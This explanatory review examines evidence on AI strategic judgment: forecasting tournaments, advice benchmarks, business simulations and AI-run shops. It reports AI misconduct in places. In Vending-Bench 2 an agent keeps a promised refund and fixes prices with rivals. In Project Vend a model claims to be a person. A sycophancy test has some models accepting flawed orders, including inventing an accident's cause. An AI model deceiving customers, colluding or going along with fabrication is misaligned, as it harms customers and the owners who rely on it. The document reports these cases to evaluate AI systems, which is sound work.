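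Suppose the bakery's managers forecast that station shops in the neighbouring country will sell €5 million of bread and coffee in their first year, while an AI system forecasts €3.2 million. The shops open and sell €3 million. The managers' forecast was off by €2 million and the system's by €0.2 million, so the system forecast demand much more accurately.

Suppose the owners had also asked the system, before the shops opened, which plan would earn the most over five years. Suppose it had accurately predicted a profit of €4 million from supplying a supermarket chain, €2 million from station shops and €1 million from staying at home, and had recommended the supermarkets. That contract would have taken 70% of the kitchen's output, which would have let one customer dictate prices. The owners want to leave their children an independent business, so the recommendation would have been wrong for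 them despite the accurate predictions.

A human consultant with the same instructions could have made the same mistake. But more accurate forecasts wouldn't have prevented it, because the mistake was choosing five-year profit as the goal. They also wouldn't have revealed an option that wasn't on the list, such as selling through existing cafés. Similarly, if a research group had a formula that perfectly predicted which of ten proposals would get the most citations, someone would still have to write the proposals and decide whether the group wants citations.

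The evidence that people do poorly at strategy is strong for prediction but much weaker for choosing goals and finding options. Meehl and Tetlock could compare predictions with events, but no one has a similar record of how often boards pursue the wrong goal or overlook the best plan. The lack of such a record also weakens the case that strategy is harder to automate, because that case assumes people are better than AI at choosing goals and finding options.

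## Tests of AI predictions about ventures and events

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategic judgment to score, so researchers have compared people and AI on it more directly than on the rest. The main difficulty is that a model's training data may include the outcomes it is asked to predict, such as which start-ups of 2019 had done well by 2026. Prospective tests avoid this because researchers record the predictions before the outcomes occur.

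### Thirty projects on Kickstarter

Csaszar and colleagues ran a prospective test on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards proposed products. They chose 30 American technology projects that were close to their deadlines, had funding goals of at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training ended. The evaluators predicted which projects would raise the most money. They made all their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers archived them publicly before anyone knew the results.

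The evaluators read a summary of about 500 words for each project, which GPT-5 had written from the campaign page. It described the problem, the product, the team and the risks, but left out all names and the money pledged so far. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. Each time, the model wrote a short analysis and picked a winner. Each project's number of wins determined its place in that model's ranking.

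A group of 346 managers from the online panel Prolific shared the same 870 comparisons, doing three each. Three investors, all MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting, ranked the 30 projects from printed sheets while on camera.

The main score was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a ranking in exactly the wrong order. The formula is

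ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place. The table applies it to the four projects that raised the most, with two invented forecasters.

| Project | Raised | Actual place | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control ring for keyboard users | $481,926 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Modular vacuum cleaner | $428,684 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
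| Compact milling machine | $138,547 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robot carpet cleaner | $74,373 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forecaster A swapped the top two, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Forecaster B put the most successful project last, so the squared differences add up to 12 and the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. B still ordered three of the six pairs correctly, as many as random guessing would on average, but the correlation is negative because squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones.

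In the real tournament, the best models did much better than the people:

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The paper's detailed results give the best investor 67%, which makes the gap smaller than the introduction's "roughly 60%" would make it. The University of Michigan news release *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) repeats the introduction's figure.

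#### How certain is the gap?

Thirty projects are a small sample, so the correlations are imprecise. The usual way to get an interval for a correlation r is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.74, z is 0.95, and its 95% interval is 0.95 ± 1.96/√27, or 0.57 to 1.33. Converted back to a correlation, the interval is about 0.52 to 0.87. The same method gives an interval of 0.11 to 0.70 for the best investor.

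Everyone ranked the same 30 projects, so one unusual project could lower everyone's score at once, and overlapping intervals therefore don't settle the comparison. To account for this, Csaszar and colleagues resampled the 30 projects thousands of times, allowing repeats, and calculated the gap in scores each time. Gemini's lead over the managers was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063).

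Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so luck probably contributed to its score. On 26 further projects, its correlation fell to about 0.63, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got about 0.69. GPT-5 Mini, one of the best models in the first round, dropped to 0.49. Many of the new projects raised almost nothing, which made them harder to rank. The top models' ability to pick winners held up fairly well, but their exact order changed. No people took part in the second round.

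#### A forecaster with one rule

The published list of projects is enough to test a much simpler forecasting method. Of the first 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. Ranking every physical product above every software project, with ties within each group, would have had a correlation of 0.63, which is higher than any of the investors achieved and not far below the best models.

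This rule was chosen after seeing the results. But on the second set of projects it scores 0.58, which is better than GPT-5 Mini. Someone who follows Kickstarter might have known the rule already, and the summaries made it obvious which projects were apps.

The rule predicted outcomes fairly well from one easy pattern, so the managers' poor score is weak evidence that people can't predict them. The best models probably used more than this pattern, but 30 projects are too few to confirm their 0.11 lead over the rule.

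It also weakens an argument that Csaszar and colleagues make against Teppo Felin. They argue that models which only reproduced patterns from their training data shouldn't do so well on ventures that didn't exist during training. But a single pattern from past ventures would have been enough for most of that success, because the new ventures followed it too. Csaszar and colleagues concede that their test may not have needed the new causal theories Felin has in mind.

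#### Were the people a strong baseline?

The managers' experience of evaluating business alternatives was self-reported, and nothing suggests they knew about crowdfunding. They earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work. A few of the most accurate could win a bonus of up to $100, but the consent form described accuracy as closeness to "the collective wisdom of the crowd", which isn't the same as predicting the money raised.

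The investors had more relevant experience and a better incentive, since each was paid $400 and the best of them received another $400. But there were only three of them, and they had to rank 30 projects directly. The paper describes this kind of ranking as error-prone and gives that as the reason for having the models compare pairs. The models therefore had a better procedure in addition to any better judgment. An investor who made 870 comparisons might also have done better, but no investor would work that way, so a model's ability to make them is a real advantage in practice.

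Smelser reports that Csaszar doesn't claim a "chess moment" for strategy, partly because strategic foresight has no recognised champion to beat, as chess had in Garry Kasparov.

The summaries may have favoured the models too. Backers on Kickstarter watch videos, look at photographs and judge how professional a page seems, while GPT-5 was told to ignore colours, layout and graphic design. Backers can also see the running total of pledges. Hiding it from the evaluators made the comparison fair, but real investors would have looked at it. Some of the campaigns had been open for more than six weeks, so anyone who visited their pages could have made a much better forecast than any evaluator in the study.

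#### Picking the biggest winners

An investor cares more about finding the few big successes than about ranking the failures. Csaszar and colleagues therefore also measured how much money an evaluator's five favourites raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. Several models scored above 83%, the managers scored 85%, and the best result among the investors was 50%.

The managers' surprising result depends on two projects, the control ring and the vacuum cleaner, which raised 69% of all the money in the tournament and 78% of the top five's total. An evaluator needed both among their five favourites to score above 83%. The managers chose both, unlike the investors. With so few winners, one different choice can move an evaluator from the top group to the bottom one.

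#### Averaging people and models

Averaging forecasts didn't help much here, though it often beats the best single forecast because independent errors partly cancel out. Gemini alone had a correlation of 0.74. Combining it with the best investor gave 0.67, and the three best models together got about 0.69. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but chance could easily explain that small gain.

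The paper warns of an "augmentation trap", in which combining a person's judgment with a better machine's makes the result worse. This is a fair warning against giving a weak forecaster the same weight as a strong one. But the study provides little evidence about people who work with AI, because the researchers combined separate rankings afterwards and nobody discussed a project with a model.

#### Which models predicted best

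The tournament also provides evidence on whether models that are better at coding are better at strategy. Csaszar and colleagues compared how well each model forecast with its scores on three standard tests. Models that forecast better tended to score higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, but there was no clear link between forecasting and scores on a coding test or a test of broad knowledge.

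That is slight evidence against the hope that training on code will make models good at strategy. But the comparison covered only 19 models, several of them closely related, and Claude models did poorly on Kickstarter despite high scores on common tests. A modest link with coding could easily have gone unnoticed.

#### What Kickstarter leaves out of strategy

The bakery's owners face part of the same task, because they also have to judge from a short description whether strangers will want to buy something. But Kickstarter results come within weeks, whereas the owners will wait years for theirs. Success on Kickstarter also means only that people pledged money. The vacuum cleaner might still arrive late, break or lose money on every sale.

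The evaluators had no influence on the results either. If the bakery's owners choose station shops, their own decisions about managers, prices and bread will affect how the shops do, so they have to forecast their own performance as well as customers' reactions. A rival may also respond. Csaszar and colleagues name both problems as subjects for later tests.

### Predicting how investors react to acquisitions

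Buying another company is closer to what most people mean by strategy. *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making* (Qu, Kumar and Tong, 2026) describes a program that predicted how the stock market would react when American companies announced acquisitions. The reaction was the change in the buyer's share price from the day before the announcement to the day after, minus the change expected from the share's usual relationship with the wider market.

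The program was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, rather than a language model. It learned from 10,590 deals between 1976 and 2012, with 286 facts about each, and then predicted the reactions to 2,647 later deals. The most useful facts were the size of the deal relative to the buyer, whether the target was a listed company, and how much of the price the buyer paid in shares.

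The program explained only 4.1% of the variation in the later reactions. It predicted the direction correctly for 1,530 of the 2,647 deals, or 57.8%. Predicting a positive reaction every time would have been right for 1,525 deals, or 57.6%. Qu and colleagues instead compare the program's result with 50% for a coin toss and with 51.8%, the share of positive reactions among the earlier deals, when they were less common.

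The program's predictions did carry some information. Investors reacted positively to 60% of the deals for which it predicted a positive reaction, and to 50% of those for which it predicted a negative one. Qu and colleagues calculate that if the buyers had dropped every deal with a negative prediction, their shareholders would have been about $13.5 billion better off, or nearly $20 million per dropped deal. This calculation treats three days of share prices as the value of an acquisition, and a few enormous deals may account for much of the total.

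Qu and colleagues point out that investors have profited from stock-market predictions with similarly low explanatory power. But an investor can spread such a small advantage over thousands of trades, while a company that makes one large acquisition in ten years can't. For that company, the difference between 60% and 50% might not outweigh what its managers know about the target.

No person in this study's main comparisons predicted the market's reaction. The managers had chosen the deals, perhaps for reasons investors didn't share, such as keeping a supplier away from a rival. *Can AI Do Strategy?* therefore overstates the result when it cites the study as showing that machine learning can outperform human decision makers.

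One result suggests that the managers chose fairly well. The program predicted an average reaction of 0.66% for the real deals, 0.56% for imaginary deals between the same buyers and random targets, and 0.59% for imaginary deals with similar targets. But Qu and colleagues had to assume typical prices and payment methods for the imaginary deals, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why agreement with investors is not accuracy

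Researchers can ask investors to judge business plans instead of waiting for results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) did this using applications to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and advice. They chose ten of the 309 applications, five accepted and five rejected, and had GPT-3.5 write a version of each. Investors were at least as interested in the AI plans as in those of the entrepreneurs the accelerator had accepted. In a separate start-up competition, a language model's ratings of plans correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capital and angel investors.

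The first result probably understates what AI can now do, because GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and current models are far more capable. The result also has some direct value, since a start-up needs investors to like its plan. But investors can like a plan that later fails, and a fluent model may be particularly good at writing such plans.

The correlation of 0.52 with investors' ratings is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose those ratings had a correlation of 0.2 with the companies' eventual results. The model's correlation with the same results could then be anywhere between −0.73 and 0.94. The model might share the investors' mistakes, or it might disagree with them only where they were wrong.

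The Kickstarter tournament shows that a model's agreement with a human investor can be a misleading measure of its foresight. The weakest investor's ranking was almost unrelated to the results, scoring 0.04 for foresight, and a model that copied it perfectly would have received the same score.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Predicting Kickstarter pledges or share prices tests narrow kinds of foresight. Forecasting contests cover elections, wars, economic figures and company news, and they offer a much stronger human baseline, the superforecasters. These people ranked in about the top 2% in forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock helped run from 2011 to 2015. Unlike managers or investors, they earned their title through measured accuracy.

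Forecasting contests usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which developers also use to train models on forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a rival chain will open a shop in the neighbouring country this year. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. She expects the best score when she reports what she believes, so forecasters can improve their scores by knowing more and by being honest about what they don't know.

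ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly tests models on new questions and has compared them with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. This gap is small, since a forecaster who was right to be 91% sure of every answer would expect a score of about 0.081, and one who was right to be 89% sure would expect about 0.10. Using a straight-line trend, the institute projected that the best models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

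An AI system also won one of the seasonal forecasting cups on Metaculus in 2026. The win is impressive because the cups attract many experienced forecasters. But a cup has only a few dozen questions, so luck affects who comes first. The scoring also rewards answering every question and updating forecasts often, which is easier for a program to keep up than for a person. Winning a cup therefore doesn't prove that a system would beat a superforecaster who spent as much effort on each question.

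Most of these questions resolve within weeks or months. A model released in February 2026 can't have a prospective record on year-long questions before February 2027, and its developer will probably have replaced it by then. The newest models therefore have almost no record on the longer questions that matter most to the bakery. Older models' results on those questions are a guide to the newest models only if improvement on short questions carries over to long ones. It may not, because the distant future depends more on events that nobody has thought of, and human forecasters are also much less accurate that far ahead.

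### From a forecast to a decision

The evidence so far suggests that AI is at least close to good human forecasters on short questions. This supports the parity view for one part of strategic judgment, when people and AI have the same information.

Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose station shops abroad would earn the bakery €3 million if they succeeded and lose €2 million if they failed. Opening them is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 40%. If the managers' forecast is 60% and an AI system's more accurate forecast is 75%, the owners should open the shops either way, so the extra accuracy is worth nothing to them. If the forecasts are 45% and 35% instead, the decision depends on which one the owners use. The two improvements in accuracy would have similar effects on a Brier score, so a company would need to know how often a better forecast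 would have changed its decision.

Somebody also has to work out the €3 million, the €2 million and the list of options. In every test described here, the researchers or contest organisers chose the question and made sure it would have a clear answer.

The owners have to decide for themselves which questions to ask. They might ask for a forecast of the price of flour and get an excellent one, when they should have asked whether commuters abroad eat breakfast at home. An AI system could suggest the second question, but none of these tests would have counted that toward its score.

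## Tests of AI advice, decisions and business management

Even with a forecast, the bakery's owners have to decide what to do, so researchers have also tested AI systems that recommend a course of action, run a simulated company or manage a real shop. These tests cover more of strategic judgment than forecasting tests do, but few of the tasks have a clear right answer, so the results depend heavily on who wrote the scoring rules.

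### Written advice to executives

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of written advice. The researchers, who work at Sovrano AI, recruited 47 professionals with European business experience. The professionals wrote 413 questions about finance, marketing, products and general business, based on cases they had worked on. Each question's writer also made a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should contain.

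Six models answered the questions without tools, files or any chance to ask for more information. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general qualities such as reasoning, clarity and practicality.

The best model, Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the 413 questions. The experts solved 92.4%, but they answered only 33 of the questions, and the models did worse on those 33 than on the rest.

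| | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, the 33 shared questions | Checklist met, the 33 | General quality out of 5, the 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | not tested | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 |

So on the same questions, the gap is 53 percentage points rather than 36. However, the experts who answered each question had also written it and its checklist. Suppose the bakery's finance director writes a question about entering the neighbouring country and lists eight points she would want to see in an answer. Her own answer will cover nearly all eight. An equally capable finance director might cover five and add three good points that aren't on the list.

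The scores fit this explanation. Fable 5 was 40 percentage points behind on the checklists but only 0.29 points behind on general quality, where the authors had less of an advantage. Still, the graders preferred the expert's answer to all six models' answers in 74% of rankings. This suggests the experts' answers really were better, although the graders could see the checklists and may have partly relied on them when ranking.

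The researchers also selected questions in a way that put AI at a disadvantage. Authors had to keep rewriting a question or its checklist until an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. Questions did not have to be difficult for people. One question asked which single European country an American software company should enter, with a fixed budget and directors who disagreed. It closely resembles the bakery's decision, and the researchers rejected it because Haiku met 96% of the checklist.

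#### Does the checklist test the choice?

In a published example, the head of a German grocery chain has to choose between opening 300 shops in Italy, forming a joint venture there, and investing mainly in Germany with a small Italian trial. The chain has too much debt to borrow heavily. The model recommended the third option. Its stated reasons were that opening 300 shops would break the borrowing limit and that a joint venture would give away too much of the profit.

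One grader said the memo met 2 of the 8 points, and the other gave it 1.5. The checklist required the total investment for each year, a comparison of labour costs with and without Italy, and a way to reduce each major risk, all in a one-page memo. None of the points specified which option was right, so a memo recommending the 300 shops could have met them all.

*EuroExec* is therefore fairly good evidence that models leave out analysis that professionals expect. It is much weaker evidence that models choose worse strategies, because nobody knows how the recommended strategies would have turned out.

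The graders didn't fully share a professional standard either. For the grocery memo, one grader's general quality scores averaged 4.2 out of 5 and the other's averaged 1.8. Across the whole test, two graders' general scores for the same answer had a correlation of only 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the checklists. With 413 questions, this is enough agreement to rank the models reliably, but any single grade is weak evidence of the quality of the advice.

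### Vague questions and flawed instructions

Real companies often ask for advice without saying clearly what they want. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote ten strategic problems, ten medium-term problems and ten about daily operations. They put three kinds of ambiguity into each. A problem might contain a vague goal, two conflicting instructions and an event whose outcome was unknown.

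Four models first had to identify the kinds of ambiguity in each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat 83.3%. Random guessing would have averaged 75%, because the task was to pick the three kinds present from a list of four, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Three management scholars classified 15 of the problems and identified their ambiguities, with an average accuracy of 86.7%. This is within the models' range, but the scholars saw fewer problems and worked under different instructions, so it is only a rough human baseline.

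The same scholars then answered the questions Gemini had asked about the ambiguities. Gemini wrote its advice with none, two or all three ambiguities resolved, and Claude scored it. When all three were resolved, the score for respecting the problem's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5. Agreement with the recommendation and the quality of its justification also improved.

Some of that rise is almost automatic, since a constraint is easier to respect once someone has spelled it out. In the paper's main example, a company must decide whether to launch an AI companion that makes some users emotionally dependent. Gemini recommended launching with safeguards both before and after the clarification, though it gave better reasons the second time.

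The practicality score hardly changed, so a vague question produced a plan that looked about as practical as the plan for a clear one. The bakery's owners couldn't tell from a confident list of next steps whether the system had understood what they wanted.

The paper contradicts itself on whether strategic problems are harder for AI than operational ones. In its statistical comparisons and the description of its charts, strategic advice did better than operational advice on respecting constraints and on agreement, but a later passage reports the opposite for both.

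#### When the manager is wrong

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. They put a flawed instruction into each of three problems and gave the problems to the four models. In one, "broad market adoption" of a worldwide product was defined as 100 users in the first month. In another, a company had to move half its customers from bottles to tubes without selling fewer bottles. In the third, managers had to invent the cause of an accident.

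Claude challenged all three instructions, while DeepSeek accepted them all. GPT-5.1 and Gemini accepted the target of 100 users but refused to invent a cause. Gemini also rejected the order about bottles, while GPT-5.1 pointed out the problem and then tried to reinterpret the goal.

The paper treats the order about bottles as mathematically impossible, but a company could meet it by finding new customers for the bottles, so GPT-5.1's answer may have been reasonable. The test shows that some models accept bad instructions, but three problems and one answer from each model are too few to show how often they do.

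Neither of those tests has a human baseline, because no people were given the same problems or flawed instructions. Employees also go along with their managers' mistakes, sometimes because they fear for their jobs. The study can still show that models acting as strategists can differ a lot in their ability and willingness to disagree, even when all of them can write a competent plan.

### Managing a simulated company

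In a simulation, unlike in a written plan, each year's decisions change the company's position in the next, so the player has to deal with their consequences. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. It compared their results with those of 249 MBA students at a leading American business school, each playing for the first time.

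The player manages a battery company for eight years. At first, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a newer type brings in the rest. Sales of the established type fall from around the fourth year as foreign competitors cut prices. The newer type needs several years of research before it appeals to many customers, and then its sales can grow very quickly.

One year works like this:

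1. A program collects the company's sales, profits, research results, customer preferences and market news. It replaces all the names that might identify the simulation and sends the information to the model.
2. The model replies with 14 numbers and an explanation. For each type of battery, it sets a sales forecast, a price and five research budgets.
3. The program checks that the research budgets don't exceed 3% of the revenue that the model's forecasts imply. If the model forecasts $200 million, for example, it can spend up to $6 million. If the numbers break the rules, the model has up to three chances to correct them.
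4. The simulation works out how many batteries customers buy, how far the research gets and how much the company earns.
5. The simulation fires the player if sales fall too far short of the forecasts or the company loses money for three years in a row. Otherwise the next year begins from the new position.

The steps depend on one another. A higher forecast allows more research but makes the company more likely to miss the forecast. Spending on the new batteries reduces profit now and may bring in nothing for years. A player can run out of money by moving too early, but is left with a declining business if they never move.

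#### Why newer models did worse

The first language models did badly, and later ones improved until early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat the average student. But several larger or later models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse than the average student.

The weaker group earned high profits from the old batteries but invested too little in the new ones. In their explanations, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the long wait for results and the need to save limited money for the main business. Some were also fired early. When Allen and McDonald turned off the firing rule, the same models still made good profits but little progress with the new technology.

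The scoring partly explains this result. The composite score is the average of three measures (total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new batteries), each scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best:

score = (profit + revenue + new-technology revenue) / 3

A model that scored 0.9 on profit, 0.3 on revenue and 0.1 on new technology would get 0.43 overall. A more balanced model with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.57, despite making less profit. Total revenue and new-technology revenue were also correlated across the models (0.76), so the score favours growth.

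The models' instructions were only to make the year's strategic decisions, and did not set growth as a goal. The students weren't told what to maximise either, but their course was about how established companies respond to new technology, so they had a good idea of what the exercise was about.

Allen and McDonald gave the models clearer instructions, telling them to focus on the new technology. This should have fixed the problem if the models had only misunderstood the goal. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, but still not as well as the best earlier models had done with the neutral instructions. Some of those earlier models now did much worse, because they neglected the old batteries and got fired. The later models seem to have been weak at balancing the two businesses, while the earlier ones seem to have balanced them well only when the instructions didn't favour one side.

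#### A future with only one outcome

The Back Bay Battery simulation is deterministic, so the same decisions always lead to the same results. The new batteries always become valuable if the player does the right research. In the real world, many promising technologies fail, and a manager who refuses to fund them is sometimes right. A player who always invests in the new technology will look wise in the simulation, even if they can't tell good technologies from bad.

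Csaszar and colleagues make a related criticism, that simulations measure performance against known payoffs rather than foresight about uncertain events, which is why they predicted the results of real Kickstarter projects. Training a model in a simulator has the same drawback.

The models may also have known the game already. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four described it accurately, but none could give useful advice when asked about it under its invented name. That check used only the name, so a model might still recognise the game from the full description. If so, prior knowledge should have raised the newer models' scores, which would make their poor results more surprising.

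#### Weighing advice from four executives

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, tested a different part of a chief executive's job. In 13 invented situations, a model had to move money between a company's divisions after reading conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who each had some information of their own. The researchers used fixed rules to score each plan on how well it combined the advice, whether it was bold enough, whether it took past decisions into account and whether it was allowed.

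In one case, a company had only about eight months of cash left, and one of its divisions served a fast-growing market. The head of marketing wanted to move 20–25% of the money into that division before the opportunity passed. The head of finance warned that the banks might object, while the head of technology said the division couldn't yet absorb more than 6 percentage points.

GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85 out of 100, and Gemma moved 14% and scored 82. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief, moved 21% and scored 54. Two models moved only 6–7% and scored 61 and 68 for being too cautious, which is odd because they came closest to the head of technology's limit. The score depends on how much risk the researchers thought the company should take, and sensible directors could disagree about that.

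All five models did best at producing plans that obeyed the rules and worst at boldness. In 21 of the 65 attempts, the evaluator found that the plan wasn't bold enough for the company's situation. Together with Allen and McDonald's result, this might suggest that language models are generally too cautious.

That conclusion would be premature. The models that Dai and colleagues call "frontier" are small or old, such as the nine-billion-parameter Nemotron and a Claude model from 2024. Each model tried each situation only once, and no people took part. Some models made the opposite mistake in particular cases. The test is more useful for showing how a model can produce a valid plan and still fail, for instance by following one adviser and ignoring the other three.

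### Advice to people who make the decisions

Companies today mostly use AI to help people decide. In the best-known experiment on this, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. According to Allen and McDonald, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more work on a range of ordinary consulting tasks, took over 25% less time and produced results more than 40% higher in quality.

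The effect reversed on one business case, which required consultants to combine unclear, company-specific information. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those without it. They also finished faster and produced write-ups that graders marked higher, and the better writing made the wrong recommendation look more convincing.

This case resembles strategy more than the other tasks do, but the researchers designed it to be difficult for GPT-4. The 19-point difference is therefore evidence that AI can mislead experienced people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A current model might solve the case, but the risk remains whenever users can't tell that a model's advice is wrong.

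Kanis and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a language model broadened people's thinking without improving their foresight. An adviser that suggests ten ways to enter the neighbouring country may still help the owners by including some they hadn't thought of, but a longer list also gives them more bad options to choose from.

#### Small businesses in Kenya

Most tests of advice measure only graders' opinions of it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) looked at what happened to real businesses. They studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya over five months, randomly giving some access to a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp and the others an ordinary business guide.

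On average, the AI adviser made no clear difference to revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 15% better with AI, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker group asked about harder problems. That may explain the harm, or the stronger entrepreneurs may have been better at recognising which suggestions suited their business. In either case, the value of the advice depended on who asked for it, as it did when members of the British public used AI to work out what was wrong with a patient.

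These results come from an old model and very small businesses, and the effects in subgroups are less certain than the average effect. But of the tests of advice described here, only this one measured real profits. It suggests that a good score from expert graders isn't enough to show that advice will help. It doesn't show how well the system would have run the businesses itself, because the owners decided which suggestions to follow.

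### AI systems that run a shop

Running a business combines a few strategic choices with thousands of routine tasks. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench* to test whether an AI agent could run a business over a long period. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices, collect the cash and pay a daily fee of $2.

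Each of these tasks is easy, so the test mainly measures whether an agent keeps making sensible decisions over months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs. The only person who tried it finished with $844, but one person is a very weak baseline. Despite its higher average, the model was unreliable. In its worst run, it sold almost nothing and ended with less than it started with.

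The agents often failed in strange ways. An agent would assume an order had arrived when it hadn't, find that it couldn't stock the machine, and conclude that the business had failed. In one run, Claude tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a lack of memory doesn't explain all of them.

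Later models have been much steadier. *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that lasts a simulated year and also starts models with $500. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 in early 2026, compared with about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.5 a few months before. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

Opus 4.6 got its result partly by dishonest means. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and in a version with several competing machines it agreed with its rivals to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance. For the bakery, this would be a strategic failure even if profits rose, because the owners would face angry customers and perhaps a court case.

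#### A real shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a similar test with real goods and customers. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

The shop lost money. Claude found suppliers for unusual products quickly, but when a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it only promised to keep the idea in mind. Employees talked it into discounts, and it gave some items away. After a joke request for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost. It also once claimed to be a person and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

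In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. The shop expanded to other cities and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that made the system check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, which was supposed to keep the first one disciplined. The new agent reduced discounts but approved most requests for lenient treatment. Both agents came from the same family of models, so they may have shared the tendency to please customers. The system was also ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures.

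*Project Vend* has no human baseline, and many of the customers worked for the company that made the model and enjoyed trying to trick it. An ordinary shopkeeper would face fewer such attempts but would also have fewer customers willing to forgive a mistake. Still, the system improved considerably in less than a year, and much of the improvement came from giving it better records and procedures.

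### Choosing what to research

Research groups have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up what the researchers had done.

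The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, had a similar outcome. This roughly fits the difficulty view, which predicts that models can do the programming but not the research as a whole.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. It would help to have them judge other human researchers' work on the same questions without knowing who did it. The rejection is still harder to dismiss than a low score on a checklist, because the judges knew the subject well and could examine finished work.

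### Were these failures of strategy?

A system can fail at running a business without being bad at strategy. Giving away stock to a persuasive customer, for example, is a mistake in carrying out a policy, and even an excellent plan wouldn't prevent it. Whether these results suggest that strategic thinking is harder to automate than software engineering depends on which of the failures would also occur in coding.

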